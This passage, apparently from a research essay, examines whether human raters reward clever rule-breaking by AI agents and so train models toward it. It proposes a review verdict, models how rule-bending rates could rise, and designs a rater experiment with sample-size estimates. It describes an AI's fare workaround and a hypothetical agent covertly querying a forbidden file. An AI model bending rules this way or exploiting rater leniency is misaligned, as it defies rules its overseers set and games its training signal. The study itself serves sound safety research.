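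It could help to give raters a third verdict besides "kept the rule" and "broke the rule". They would choose "rule needs review" when a rule is ambiguous, when following it would defeat its purpose, or when breaking it seems harmless and sensible. The rule's author would then clarify it, and the model would try the task again under the new wording. Claude Opus 4.5's fare workaround would be a good candidate for this verdict, since a clearer policy ended the workaround without any need to decide whether it deserved praise or a penalty.

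This verdict can increase rule-bending if developers drop the comparisons that raters send for review. In the tax example with a veto, the trick wins 44% of comparisons. If half of the raters who notice the trick send it for review instead of rejecting it, and the developer discards those comparisons, the trick wins 51% of the rest. At b = 0.1, training would then raise rule-bending from 2% to about 3.3% instead of nearly eliminating it. Developers should therefore set aside every comparison from the affected task until the author has fixed the rule, including those from raters who noticed nothing.

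Admiration could also influence which cases raters send for review. To check, developers could plant clever and ordinary violations of an unambiguous rule. If raters sent more of the clever ones for review, they would be using review to excuse tricks they liked.

### An experiment that would measure the bias

None of these remedies measures how large the bias is. An experiment could measure it by comparing ratings of honest, plain and clever versions of the same work that reach the same result.

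Suppose an office asks an AI agent for last month's total spending. The rules forbid it to use a certain file in any way, because doing so locks the file for everyone else. In the honest version, the agent adds up the receipts. In the plain violation, it opens the file and copies the total. In the clever violation, it works out the total without displaying the file, by running yes-or-no queries on it that each halve the range of possible answers. All three versions report the same correct number. Both violations break the wording of the rule and lock the file for the same length of time, so if raters prefer the clever one, it can't be because it is more obedient or less harmful.

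The lock delays an office newsletter in the low-harm version and a hospital's medicine orders in the high-harm version. Every output comes with a neutral note of the same length on what the agent did, which rule applied and whether the agent followed it. Before the experiment, other people would check that the clever version seems more ingenious than the plain one but no more harmful.

Each rater would see two of the three versions, in random order, and say which is better. The possible results are easy to tell apart:

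| Comparison | No reward for cleverness | Lenient treatment | Outright preference for cleverness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clever or plain | Even | Clever wins | Clever wins |
| Clever or honest | Honest wins | Honest wins | Clever wins |
| Plain or honest | Honest wins | Honest wins | Honest wins |

If raters also preferred the plain violation to the honest version, they probably would not care about the rule, and the experiment would provide little evidence about cleverness. A second group should score single outputs, because seeing both violations may reduce leniency without removing it. Researchers could add an honest report of failure to test separately whether raters will give up a better result for honesty.

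The experiment would need many raters. Suppose the true rate at which the clever version beats the plain one is 55%, and the researchers want an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% at the usual significance level. The number of comparisons they need is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level of 0.05, 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference, 0.25 from the variance of an even choice between two options, and 0.05 from the difference between 55% and 50%. With three kinds of pair and two levels of harm, the total is 4,704 comparisons. Detecting an effect of harm takes more comparisons, about 1,560 at each level if the clever version won 55% of the time at low harm and 50% at high harm.

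These figures assume that every comparison is independent, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If each rater made eight comparisons, and those choices had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the 784 comparisons would become about 1,330, from roughly 167 people.

The researchers would also need many different scenarios, since a result from one story may depend on its details, as it could have in the malware experiments. Honekopp, Becker and Oswald, in *The meaning and suitability of various effect sizes*, explain that such data can be analyzed by rater or by rated item, and that the two approaches answer different questions. They find that comparisons between items usually have the clearest meaning. The researchers would therefore report how the clever versions did across scenarios as well as how many raters chose them.

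A 55% preference among raters for the clever version over honest work is worth detecting, because training at b = 0.1 would then raise rule-bending from 2% to about 13%. Even the 52% win rate in the original tax example was enough to more than double rule-bending, but detecting a preference that small would take about 4,900 independent comparisons for each kind of pair.
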